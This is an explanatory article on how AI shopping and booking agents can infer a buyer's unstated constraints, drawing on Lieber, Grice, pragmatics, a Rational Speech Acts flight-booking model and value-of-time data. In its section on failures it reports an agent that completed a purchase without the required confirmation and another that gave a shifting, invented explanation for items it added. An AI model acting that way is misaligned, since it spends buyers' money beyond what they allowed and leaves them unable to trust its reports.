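# How AI agents infer unstated constraints in purchase and booking instructions

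## What does an instruction to buy or book leave unsaid?

An AI shopping agent is a program that buys or books things for a person, the buyer, who describes them in ordinary language and pays for them. The agent searches shops or travel sites, compares what it finds, fills a basket, and completes the purchase if it has permission. Buyers tend to give brief instructions, such as "book a flight to Boston" or "order more coffee". Many purchases would satisfy either instruction as worded, but the buyer would not find them all equally acceptable, so the instruction is underspecified. An unstated constraint is a condition that the buyer expects the purchase to meet but did not mention. To buy anything, an agent has to act on some guess about these constraints.

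The problem is older than the software. Francis Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, described it with an errand to the butcher. Lieber was a German-born political thinker who had settled in the United States, and his treatise on how to interpret laws and other texts came out in a law journal in 1837 and 1838 and as a book in 1839. In his example a housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Nobody would call the order obscure. Yet the servant cannot carry it out, Lieber argued, until common sense and good faith have told him eight further things:

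1. He should go now, or once he has finished his other work. If the order comes in the evening, he should go the next day.
2. The money is for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the kind of meat, and the part of the animal, that this household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's regular butcher or a convenient stall, and not to some needlessly distant one.
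6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat on the way home.
8. The meat is for the family and not for him.

The housekeeper could have said all this, but each of the eight specifications would then need its own specifications, such as what counts as a fair price and how far is too far. "Where would be the end?" Lieber asked. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, added a case from the English courts. A coroner's jury had described a fireman's death in a boiler explosion on a Thames steamer in one long sentence, including details such as the half bushel of burning cinders. The court still found the document fatally defective because the jury had not stated when the explosion or the death occurred.

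Lieber went further, arguing that past a certain point, extra words make a text easier to twist. That seems truer of statutes, which hostile readers search for loopholes, than of errands, where the agent ought to be on the buyer's side. A buyer who adds "nonstop" rules out the two-stop flights. The weaker claim, that a longer instruction leaves fewer gaps but always leaves some, does apply to shopping.

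Some items on Lieber's list hold in any household. The money is never a gift, and the servant always returns the change. Other items, such as the usual cut and the usual butcher, are specific to one family, and the servant knows them because he works there. In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, the legal scholar William Eskridge (1995) argued that the order seems simple because the housekeeper and servant start from the same assumptions and nothing on the errand upsets them. An AI agent on its first errand knows a lot about how people shop but nothing about this particular household. American judges still quote Lieber's passage (Richard Posner did in 2013, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted). The law also has its own standard for how an agent should read an instruction.

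Much of the list also applies to "book a flight to Boston". The regular butcher becomes the airline with which the buyer collects miles, and the usual cut becomes an economy seat on the aisle. The agent should not spend what is left of the budget on an upgrade, or accept the insurance the airline's site offers at checkout. In "order more coffee", the word "more" refers to an earlier purchase, which probably determines the brand and grind. The quantity is less certain. Someone who bought one bag last time may want two now, but probably not a crate, or a monthly subscription, even if subscribing makes each bag cheaper.

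A booking system accepts only exact values, whereas a servant sent to the butcher could bring home a slightly different cut and the family would still have soup. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-technology company Travelport, told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that an agent given a vague request for a trip to New York cannot treat Philadelphia as close enough. The agent has to choose a city, a day and a time, whether or not the buyer specified them.

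In the neighbouring field of AI research agents, people normally leave information out of their first requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study focused on junior researchers, compares the first and final versions of 203 such requests. In 176 of them, or 87%, the final version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked some part of the scope, 37% the right terminology and 33% the user's preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. These percentages describe research questions and do not transfer to purchases. Even for research, the count is probably low because it includes only what people eventually thought to write down.

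### Five kinds of gap

Gaps in a purchase instruction come in five kinds, which call for different handling.

The most obvious omissions are details such as the flight date, the departure airport, or the number of bags of coffee. The agent is unlikely to overlook these, because the order form has a field for each and the purchase will not go through if one is empty. But the agent may fill the field with the site's default.

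A hard limit is a constraint whose breach makes the purchase unacceptable at any price, such as a nut allergy or a 9 a.m. hearing the traveller must attend. Order forms seldom have a field for hard limits, so an agent can break one and still receive a confirmation. Sometimes a buyer mentions a limit without saying what it is. Mills gives the example of a request to book a trip "within company policy", which doesn't specify whose policy applies or what it restricts.

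*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how these two sorts of omission affect agents differently. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and removed or blurred one type of information at a time. Unclear goals reduced task completion by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The constraints mostly concerned access and approval rather than allergies or deadlines, and agents were scored on rules deliberately left out of the instructions, some of which may have been hard to guess. Still, the same pattern can be expected in shopping, where an agent can't complete an order without a required date but can complete one without knowing about an allergy.

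*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents a test of requirements that users expect but never state. Two independent experts checked that each scenario's requirement was one people in general would share, rather than a quirk of its writer, and that an agent could discover it by looking around. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user does not mean current projects or files with no backup, and the agent can find out which those are by checking the backup status first. A buyer's dislike of a certain airline, never mentioned and nowhere on record, would fail both checks. It is still an unstated constraint, but missing it is a much more forgivable mistake.

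Unlike a limit, a trade-off is the rate at which a buyer would give up one good feature for another, such as money for travel time. Nearly every purchase involves one, but buyers rarely state it, perhaps because few people could put a number on it. Trade-offs have no separate category in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, which has four (unstated goals, irreversible harm, privacy and accessibility), or in *AM-Bench*, which has three. This is understandable, since both tests score each requirement as met or not met, and a slightly worse balance between price and comfort can't be scored that way. Shopping research has to deal with trade-offs. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping agents, includes a prompt that instructs the agent to keep separate running lists of hard constraints, soft preferences and negotiable constraints. An agent that lists "under $50" as a hard constraint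 will never show the buyer an excellent coffee grinder at $52. Listing a nut allergy as a preference is a far worse mistake, because the agent might then buy food that contains nuts.

Other gaps concern the buyer's situation and have little to do with the product. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded on behalf of the company's staff, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a user with impaired vision who asks for help setting up a video call with a grandmother. Starting the call is easy, but the user also needs large fonts, high contrast and voice guidance, which the agent can learn from the user's details. Such facts often create constraints of the other kinds. For example, a traveller with a leg in plaster has a hard limit on tight connections that did not apply a month earlier.

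The last kind is the extent of the agent's permission, meaning whether it should only look or also buy. In a February 2025 column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post described asking Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". A few minutes after walking away from his computer, he learned from his credit card app that he had bought some. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service and bag fees, a tip and a priority charge brought the total to $31.43. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the same total. "Find" does not ordinarily mean "buy", but Fowler had logged the agent in to accounts with saved credit cards, and earlier in the search he had told it that it could add more eggs to check a final price. The agent therefore had the means to buy and some permission to add items to a basket.

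When an instruction doesn't specify whether to buy or only look, most people would want the agent only to look. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Legal scholars writing in The Conversation (2026) cite a Bain & Company survey in which most consumers would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. These figures are for the general public and are weaker evidence about someone who has already connected a credit card to an agent, but they do favour looking over buying. Developers have mostly built their products on that assumption. The UK competition regulator's report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes early shopping agents that search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. According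 to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's agent mode asks before it makes a purchase.

Within each kind, some gaps matter much more than others. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks in a controlled way, scores every removable piece of an instruction on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Lieber's regular butcher is easy to guess and not very critical, while an allergy that the buyer has never mentioned is critical and nearly impossible to guess from the words "order some snacks".

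### Wrong inferences, execution errors and disobedience

An agent makes a wrong inference when it fills a gap in the instruction with something the buyer did not want. Many shopping mishaps that look like wrong inferences have other causes, and better guesses about the buyer would not have prevented them.

In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith posted an exchange with his agent, which had worked from a photo of his shopping list. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent had put 72 eggs in the basket, in four cartons of 18. When asked why, it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, and Smith pointed out that his list had no such line. This is an execution error, a fault in carrying out the task rather than in understanding what the buyer wanted, because Smith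 had left nothing about eggs for the agent to infer. It would be a different kind of error if his household bought 72 eggs every fortnight and the agent had added them for that reason. The agent would then have been reasoning about an unstated want, however presumptuously, but nothing in the exchange suggests that it was. The agent's own explanations are weak evidence, since it gave up the first one as soon as Smith challenged it.

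An agent can also make an execution error by misreading a page. Fowler asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. Operator had understood what he wanted but missed a minus sign. The page showed minus $13, the difference from what he was already paying.

Disobedience is a separate failure, in which the agent acts against an explicit instruction from someone with authority over it, as when a buyer writes "no subscriptions" and receives a subscription. Real cases often mix kinds of failure. Fowler's eggs were partly a case of disobedience, because OpenAI's own rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that the agent had fallen short of them. The agent also read Fowler's permission too widely, though he had never said "do not buy". He could reconstruct only some of what it did, and why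 it went on to pay remains unclear.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Checking Smith's basket against the list would have kept the eggs out, but knowing his tastes better would not have. The same check would not help a buyer who writes "milk" on the list but cannot digest lactose.

### Three flights to Boston

An invented example shows how several gaps can sit in one short request. A buyer asks an agent for "the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday", and the agent finds three:

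| Flight | Price | Stops | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $129 | two | 14 hours |
| B | $149 | one | 5.5 hours |
| C | $168 | nonstop | 2.5 hours |

Literal optimisation means choosing the option that scores best on the stated criterion and ignoring everything unstated. An agent that does this will pick Flight A because it is the cheapest, which would dismay many buyers. Flight B costs $20 more than A and saves eight and a half hours, or about $2.35 per hour saved. Flight C costs another $19 and saves three more hours, at about $6.33 per hour. If only price and travel time mattered, C would be best for a buyer who would pay more than $6.33 to avoid an hour of travelling, A for one unwilling to pay even $2.35, and B for anyone in between.

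The instruction doesn't specify which of these buyers the agent is serving, and it leaves out more than the trade-off. "On Friday" could mean leaving or arriving on Friday. The difference will seldom matter for flights B and C, but a 14-hour journey that starts after ten in the morning ends on Saturday, time zones aside. If the buyer has a wedding in Boston on Friday evening, that is a hard limit, and Flight A may be useless at any price. If an employer is paying, the $39 difference between A and C may matter very little to the traveller, though perhaps not to the employer. The buyer also gave no verb such as "find" or "book", so the words alone don't establish whether the agent should buy a ticket or list the three flights.

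## How can an agent work out what the wording implies?

People routinely understand more than a speaker's words literally mean, and an agent that could do the same would need far less detailed instructions. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), first given as lectures at Harvard in 1967, is the standard account of how people do this. Linguists later reduced his principles to a few rules of thumb, other researchers turned them into a calculation, and a group at Berkeley tried the calculation on flight bookings.

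### Grice's cooperative principle

Grice treated conversation as a joint effort in which each person expects the other to say what the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and under it he listed more specific maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Others concern truth, evidence, clarity and brevity.

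In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his answer would be irrelevant unless he thought this might be true. The driver therefore takes him to mean that the garage may be open and have petrol. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature.

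Grice required that a listener be able to work out an implicature by argument, even if in practice they grasp it immediately. For "order more coffee", the argument would run roughly as follows. The word "more" has no point unless there was an earlier order. The buyer has no reason to be obscure and knows that the agent can look that order up. Nothing in the request points to a different coffee, so the buyer means the same one again. As Grice states explicitly, such an argument works only if the buyer and the agent both have the relevant facts and each knows that the other has them. If the buyer got the last bag in a shop and the agent finds only an online order from two years ago, the same reasoning leads to the wrong coffee.

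Grice wrote his maxims for people exchanging information, and he remarked that the scheme would need widening to cover talk that directs what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that his technical term strictly covers only statements, though what people convey by giving orders is similar in many ways. Grice's own comparisons with practical tasks make the maxims easy to extend to instructions. If a car repair needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six", and someone mixing a cake does not yet want an oven cloth. By that standard, a purchase is the agent's contribution to the job, and adding travel insurance that the buyer never asked for contributes more than the job requires.

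Speakers can also cancel an implicature. "Order more coffee" suggests the same brand, but the buyer can add "but try something new" without contradiction. Context can also cancel the suggestion, for instance if the buyer has just returned the last bag for a refund. An agent should therefore treat an inferred constraint as less firm than a stated one, and drop it when the buyer's words or actions count against it.

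Often the argument supports several conclusions. Grice admitted that a listener may find an open-ended list of explanations for a remark, and that what the speaker conveys is then just as indefinite. A buyer who asks for the cheapest flight may be short of money, following an employer's rule, or assuming that all of Friday's flights take about the same time. A 14-hour journey would astonish a buyer who assumed that, but one who is short of money may have expected it. Critics think this indefiniteness seriously weakens Grice's theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says "I ate some of the cookies". The speaker could mean that he ate them all, that he left some, or that he isn't sure, and any of these could be cooperative.

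Context narrows the list of possible implications. In his chapter of Horn and Ward's *The Handbook of Pragmatics*, the linguist Laurence Horn uses a scene from the film *When Harry Met Sally*. Harry mentions that his friend Sally has a good personality, and Jess, who may go on a date with her, concludes that she can't be attractive. Harry objects that this would follow only if Jess had asked what she looked like. Similarly, a buyer who says "the cheapest" after the agent has asked whether they want the cheapest flight, the fastest or a compromise has rejected the other two options. When a buyer opens a request with the same words, they may be little more than a habit of speech.

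### What goes unsaid is normal

The flight request is hard to interpret mainly because it doesn't mention travel time. Horn and another linguist, Stephen Levinson, each proposed simpler principles for interpreting what a speaker leaves unsaid, but the two main ones lead to opposite conclusions here.

Horn's principles are "Say as much as you can" and "Say no more than you must", and each limits the other. If a man "entered a house", listeners assume it was not his own, because the speaker could easily have said "his house". If he "broke a finger", they assume it was his own, because nobody bothers to say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* gives Levinson's wording as "What isn't said, isn't" for the first pattern and "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified" for the second.

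If the flight request works like the house example, a buyer who minded a long journey would have mentioned it, so the agent may book the 14-hour flight. If it works like the finger example, the buyer wants an ordinary flight at the lowest price, and 14 hours is not ordinary for a trip that takes two and a half hours nonstop.

Linguists have tried to rank the principles. Levinson ranked "what isn't said, isn't" first, while Yan Huang generally puts the assumption of normality first. Wayne Davis, a critic of the whole approach, objects that the finger example is hard to explain under Levinson's ranking and the house example is hard to explain under Huang's.

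A more practical test is how easily the buyer could have stated the missing requirement. "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all of them do, because the speaker could have said "all" just as briefly. Similarly, a buyer who insisted on a nonstop flight would probably have said "nonstop". No single word means "without an absurdly long journey", and few people would think they needed one. An instruction that mentions neither requirement is therefore fairly good evidence that the buyer does not insist on Flight C, but poor evidence that the buyer would accept Flight A.

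Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, argues that people save effort by meaning more than they say, because they are slow to put thoughts into speech and quick to understand it. A buyer typing on a phone has even more reason to do this.

Levinson's third rule is "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal". In Horn's example, "she stopped the machine" suggests that she used the usual switch, while "she got the machine to stop" suggests that she kicked it or pulled the plug. If a buyer writes "literally whatever gets me to Boston for the least money" instead of "the cheapest flight to Boston", an agent should treat even a 14-hour flight as a real option.

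### Why no order is ever complete

Lieber thought that even a careful buyer could not avoid all this by writing everything down. About 140 years later, the American philosopher John Searle (1978) used the example of an imaginary meal to reach a similar conclusion in *Literal meaning*.

Searle imagines trying to say exactly what he means when he orders a hamburger in a restaurant, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard and not much relish. The waiter brings it encased in a cubic yard of solid plastic, or brings one that is a mile wide. Searle thinks neither fulfils the order. He also denies that he should have added "no mile wide hamburgers, please", because there would always be some further way for the order to go wrong, and if he had to rule out each one, nobody could ever say what they meant.

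He argues that a longer order would still leave some assumptions unstated, because the assumptions behind an order are indefinite in number and any sentence that states one of them makes sense only given further assumptions.

Searle did not regard these assumptions as implicatures. The passer-by who mentions a garage means more than he says, whereas the diner means exactly what he says, but even his literal order has no definite meaning without a background of restaurants, money and food that people can eat. In *The limits of expressibility*, François Recanati (2002) discusses another of Searle's examples, the verb "cut". If you ask someone to cut the grass and he stabs it with a knife, he has not done what you asked. Neither has someone who runs a lawnmower over a cake you asked him to cut. Yet "cut" is not ambiguous. Shopping agents face a similar problem with "book", because booking a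 table often costs nothing until the meal, while booking a flight normally means paying for it now.

Every agent relies on more than the words of an instruction. If a buyer asks for the cheapest ticket to Boston on Friday, the cheapest match might be a child's fare or a flight on a Friday in March. An agent that looks for an adult seat this week is already assuming things the buyer never stated, even if it then picks a 14-hour flight because it is the cheapest.

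Searle granted that the weirdness of his cases makes it hard to be sure of our intuitions about them. He also left open whether someone could write down all the assumptions speakers rely on, independently of any particular sentence. An agent needs something like that general set of assumptions, as Lieber's servant did.

Buyers can still benefit from saying more. Searle also held that whatever a person can mean, a person can say. Recanati finds that this principle, on its most natural reading, is incompatible with the restaurant argument. He considers a weaker version, in which a speaker can always put an implied point into words, but those words also depend on background assumptions. The weaker version is enough to justify adding "nonstop" to a request.

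### The listener's calculation

Grice's method yields a list of things the buyer may have meant, and the rules about silence do not reliably pick one. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and others developed from about 2012, gives each candidate a probability. The listener asks which preferences would have made the speaker choose these words:

P(preference | words) ∝ P(words | preference) × P(preference)

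The last term is the prior, the share of people who have that preference. The term before it is the chance that such a person would use these words. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get the posterior, the listener multiplies the two terms for every possible preference and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of buyers care only about price and 90% also care about time. Price-only buyers say just "cheapest" 40% of the time, and otherwise add "any route will do". The other buyers say just "cheapest" 30% of the time, and otherwise mention something about the journey.

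| Buyer | Prior | Chance of saying just "cheapest" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Also cares about time | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.31, so the posterior probability that the buyer cares only about price is 0.04/0.31, or about 13%. The word "cheapest" changes the agent's estimate by only three percentage points because both kinds of buyer use it without qualification at similar rates.

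The estimate depends mostly on the prior. If half of all buyers cared only about price, as might be true on a student travel site, the same word would give a posterior of 57%. Other wording can be much stronger evidence. Price-only buyers add "any route will do" 60% of the time, so even if 2% of the other buyers also wrote it without thinking, the phrase would raise the estimate from 10% to 77%.

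The figures 0.4 and 0.3 are assumptions. The full model calculates such figures from how a speaker would choose words for a literal-minded listener. In a simple version, each buyer chooses between "cheapest" alone and a longer phrase that makes the preference plain. The buyer picks each in proportion to the chance that the listener would then guess the preference correctly. After the longer phrase, the listener is certain to be right. After "cheapest" alone, the listener has only the prior to use, and so guesses "price only" 10% of the time. A price-only buyer will therefore use "cheapest" alone with probability 0.1/1.1, about 9%, and the other kind of buyer will do so with probability 0.9/1.9, about 47%. With these figures in the table, the posterior for a price-only buyer drops to about 2%.

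The word "cheapest" on its own can be evidence against the literal reading, since a buyer with unusual wishes would have mentioned them. This is Levinson's rule about simple expressions, put in numbers. But it assumes that buyers who care only about price know they are unusual, and someone who has always bought the cheapest ticket may see nothing to explain. Whether such buyers know this could determine whether "cheapest" raises the estimated chance that the buyer cares only about price to 13% or lowers it to 2%. In either case, the agent would probably be wrong to treat the buyer as indifferent to time.

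Most versions of the model also take the speaker's effort into account. *grices strength* (2017), a post on a blog about Grice, reproduces a researcher's summary of experiments, text analysis and computer models. The researcher concludes that speakers trade off how informative a phrase is against the effort of producing it. Including that effort in the model makes buyers of every kind more likely to use the short word "cheapest".

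### A model that books flights

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to an agent that repeatedly books flights for the same person. The agent can learn the person's preferences from both the flight they ask for and the words they use to describe it. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" may be choosing an expensive flight, but saying "JetBlue" rather than "expensive" suggests that they care about the airline.

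They represented a buyer's preferences as a reward function, a formula that scores each flight by how much the buyer would value it. Each flight has eight features, such as price, carrier and number of stops. The buyer's preferences, written θ, are eight weights, and a flight's score is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. On hearing the words u, with a set of flights M on offer, the listener updates its beliefs about the weights:

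L(θ | u, M) ∝ S(u | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

Here p is the prior, and S is the chance that a speaker with preferences θ would say u when choosing from M. After each request, the posterior serves as the prior for the next. The speaker is a mixture of two motives:

S(u | θ, M) = α × action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × reward(u | θ)

The action term models a speaker who only wants the agent to pick the right flight today. The reward term models a speaker who is describing lasting preferences, regardless of which flights are available. Lin and colleagues weight the two terms with a parameter α, which they call nearsightedness and set to 0.5. At α = 1 the speaker thinks only of the current booking, and at α = 0 only of telling the agent what to value.

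The action term itself has two steps:

action(u | θ, M) = Σ refer(u | ξ, M) × opt(ξ | θ, M)

The sum runs over every flight ξ in the set. The factor "opt" is the chance that a speaker with these preferences has flight ξ in mind. In the experiments, the speaker always had the top-scoring flight in mind. The factor "refer" is the chance that the speaker would use the words u to point to ξ. It is high when a simpler program, trained only to match requests to flights, would choose ξ given u.

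Suppose a buyer has looked at the three Boston flights and says "the cheapest one". The action term then favours preferences under which Flight A is the best choice despite taking 14 hours, which means valuing an hour at less than $2.35. The reward term suggests only that the buyer cares about a low price, and leaves open how much they value time. But the buyer in the original example hasn't seen the flights, so asking for the cheapest one doesn't mean they have chosen to spend 14 hours travelling. For that buyer, α ought to be close to zero, and the same is probably true for most people who hand the whole search to an agent.

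To test the model, Lin and colleagues built a data set called FlightPref by pairing workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a booking game. One player was the buyer, who received a secret set of preferences, and the other was the booking assistant. In the first round, both saw three flights, and the buyer described the best one in ordinary words. In each later round, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the best one or ask for another description. Both players gained points for a right guess, with more if the assistant guessed without asking, and lost points for a wrong one. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, ranging from "jetblue one" and "anything but american" to long accounts of what the buyer liked.

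Lin and colleagues then had the model play the assistant and measured its held-out accuracy, which is how often the preferences it had inferred predicted the buyer's true favourite in sets of three flights not used in the game. They tested 1,000 sets, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
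| Combined (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |

For comparison, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would score 60.2%. The combined model scores 1.3 points higher than the reward-only version, a small but statistically significant difference. The action-only method represents the earlier approach of working backwards from the chosen flight. Most of the improvement over that method comes from treating the words as a description of what the buyer values.

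Early in a game, the descriptions mattered more, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. The choices became more useful with time, because people kept mentioning the same features while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight. A fixed α is also a crude compromise, since some requests are mostly about today's flight and others are mostly about taste. When Lin and colleagues let the program switch to whichever single method would do better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. No real agent could do that, because it would need to know the right answer in advance. The wording of a request such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight" doesn't show whether the person likes JetBlue or is just identifying the flight.

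FlightPref is now dated. It read each request with BERT, a small language model by today's standards, and its designers specified the eight features by hand. Current agents use large general-purpose language models, which usually have no separate formula for how buyers talk and no list of weights that a designer could inspect. The *AM-Bench* results suggest that these agents do not reliably act on what users leave out, although their broader knowledge should help them judge what is normal.

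### Careless buyers, other cultures and talking to machines

All these methods assume that the buyer chose the words for a reason. Grice's "dull" explanation of why people follow his maxims was that they learn to as children and stopping would take effort. He hoped to show that following them is also rational, but was not certain that anyone could. *grices strength* notes that psychologists have found that speakers give both too much information and too little. A model can account for some of this by including the speaker's effort, as the paper proposes, but it still needs realistic figures for how people talk.

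The flight calculation can account for careless wording. Suppose half the buyers of each kind type "cheapest" out of habit, whatever they want, and the other half behave as before. The chance of typing the bare word rises to 0.7 for price-only buyers and 0.65 for the rest. The probability that a buyer who types it cares only about price then falls from 13% to about 11%, almost back to the prior. Carelessness therefore does little harm if the agent allows for it, but it does damage when the agent treats a stray word as a considered choice or an omission as a decision.

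FlightPref is weak evidence on this point. Lin and colleagues tested their model only on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two players had understood each other best. Unlike someone booking a single trip, the players also had a reason to explain their tastes, because doing so earned points in later rounds. Because the preferences were random, some players had to want higher prices, and Lin and colleagues began each game with a prior that treated every set of preferences as equally likely. They suggested that future work use real preferences and a more natural prior. The result of the Boston calculation depended mostly on the prior, so an agent with a good prior might do better than these results suggest.

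Horn reports that some linguists and ethnographers, following a 1976 paper by Keenan, concluded that Grice's maxims depend on culture. He replies that the maxims are default settings, not rules of conduct or observations about how a particular society talks. In his view, speakers can convey things by departing from these defaults because both sides know them. That may well answer the objection, but an agent still has to know which defaults a particular buyer has in mind. A buyer who asks only for "coffee" means instant in some households and whole beans in others.

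Levinson's rule about abnormal phrasing is especially risky here. A buyer writing in a second language may ask for "a flight that has the price most low" with nothing unusual in mind, and an agent that took the odd wording as a hint would be misreading a lack of practice with the language. Politeness can instead lead an agent to infer too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the wish to be polite often clashes with Grice's maxims, and that speakers frequently hold back information that might offend or disappoint. A buyer who writes "something a little earlier might be nice, if it's no trouble" may have a hard limit, such as a 9 a.m. hearing.

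Buyers may also talk to an agent differently than they would to a person. On Grice's definition, a speaker conveys something by implicature only if he thinks the listener can work it out. Someone who thinks of the agent as a search box may type "flight boston friday cheapest", and the missing travel time is almost no evidence of what the buyer wants. Someone who expects a machine to take everything literally may instead list the airline, the seat, the bags and the departure window. If that buyer doesn't limit stops, that is much better evidence that stops are acceptable. An agent can often tell from the rest of the message which kind of buyer wrote it. FlightPref can't show how common each kind is, because its players were writing to other people.

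Buyers will also adapt to the agents they use. After one 14-hour journey, a buyer who cares about time will probably stop saying just "cheapest". If such buyers used "cheapest" alone only 5% of the time instead of 30%, the posterior probability that someone who says it cares only about price would rise from 13% to 47%. Two agents could therefore need to interpret the same request differently, depending on what their buyers have learned to spell out.

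## What goes wrong when an agent optimises only what was stated?

The three flights to Boston show how much a literal reading can cost. Suppose the buyer who asked for the cheapest one would in fact pay $30 to save an hour of travelling and $40 to avoid a stop. The agent doesn't know this, and the buyer may never have put it into numbers. The true cost of a flight to this buyer is:

true cost = price + ($30 × hours) + ($40 × stops)

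| Flight | Price | Cost of time | Cost of stops | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $129 | $420 | $80 | $629 |
| B | $149 | $165 | $40 | $354 |
| C | $168 | $75 | $0 | $243 |

An agent that optimises only the stated criterion correctly picks Flight A, which saves $39 in fare compared with Flight C but leaves the buyer $386 worse off.

A would still be a bad choice even if the two invented rates were far too high. Even if buyers didn't mind stops at all, A would beat C only for those who value their time below about $3.39 an hour, which is the $39 saving divided by the 11.5 extra hours. Some of those buyers would be better off with B.

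### What travellers pay to save time

Economists have estimated both rates from how people choose between tickets that differ in price, duration and stops. Using a 10% sample of US domestic tickets from 2011, Ennen, Allroggen and Malina (2019), in *Non-stop versus connecting air services*, estimated that travellers would pay $15.20 to save an hour in the air, $23.80 to save an hour waiting for a connection, and $140 to avoid a stop, on top of the value of the time saved. They attributed the $140 to the nuisance of changing planes and the risk of delays and missed connections.

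*Accounting for Price Endogeneity in Airline Itinerary Choice Models* (Lurkin, Garrow and colleagues, 2016) used more than three million tickets for travel in May 2013 to estimate how much travellers value their time. The estimates were $43.36 an hour for cheaper types of ticket and $83.30 for more expensive ones. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the values in its *Treatment of Time* to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. These are $36.10 an hour for personal air travel and $63.20 for business travel, in 2015 dollars. The FAA derives them from incomes and wages, not from choices between flights.

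| Source of the rates | An hour of travel | A stop | Loss from booking A instead of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented buyer | $30 | $40 | $386 |
| Ennen and colleagues | $15.20 | $140 | $416 |
| Lurkin and colleagues, cheaper tickets | $43.36 | not counted | $460 |
| FAA, personal travel | $36.10 | not counted | $376 |

The losses based on published rates are low estimates, because the second row prices waiting time at the lower in-the-air rate and the last two rows omit stops. The invented $30 an hour falls within the published range, and the invented $40 per stop is less than a third of the published figure. Even the lowest published hourly rate is more than four times the $3.39 at which A and C would tie.

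These are averages in old dollars, and applying them to 11.5 extra hours assumes that the last hour is no worse than the first, which is probably false for a traveller who loses a night's sleep.

### Why omitted features end up at extremes

Flight A is the worst of the three on both features the buyer left out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show why an agent with an incomplete score tends to make such choices. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility, U, rises with each one. For a flight, these might be a low price, a short journey and few stops. Resources are limited, which they write as C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s, so the agent can't keep raising every attribute at once. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, b_k. The agent's score includes only J of the L attributes, and the agent keeps changing the state to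 improve that score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its score, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute at its floor may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is sure to be bad. Optimising any incomplete score will eventually push the person below any given level of utility, however low, provided the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to something impossible or unwelcome.

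Diminishing returns are enough to meet that condition, given some technical assumptions. As an attribute grows, further increases must add less and less value per unit of resources, eventually approaching zero. The flights show a similar pattern. Moving from C to B saves $19 and adds $130 of inconvenience in time and stops, or $6.84 for each dollar saved. Moving from B to A saves $20 and adds $295, or $14.75 for each dollar saved.

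Optimising only the stated goals can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The system's score includes only the first two. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls, ending lower than it started whichever two attributes the designers put in the score. A fare search can also begin well, by replacing a $300 nonstop flight with an otherwise identical one at $168.

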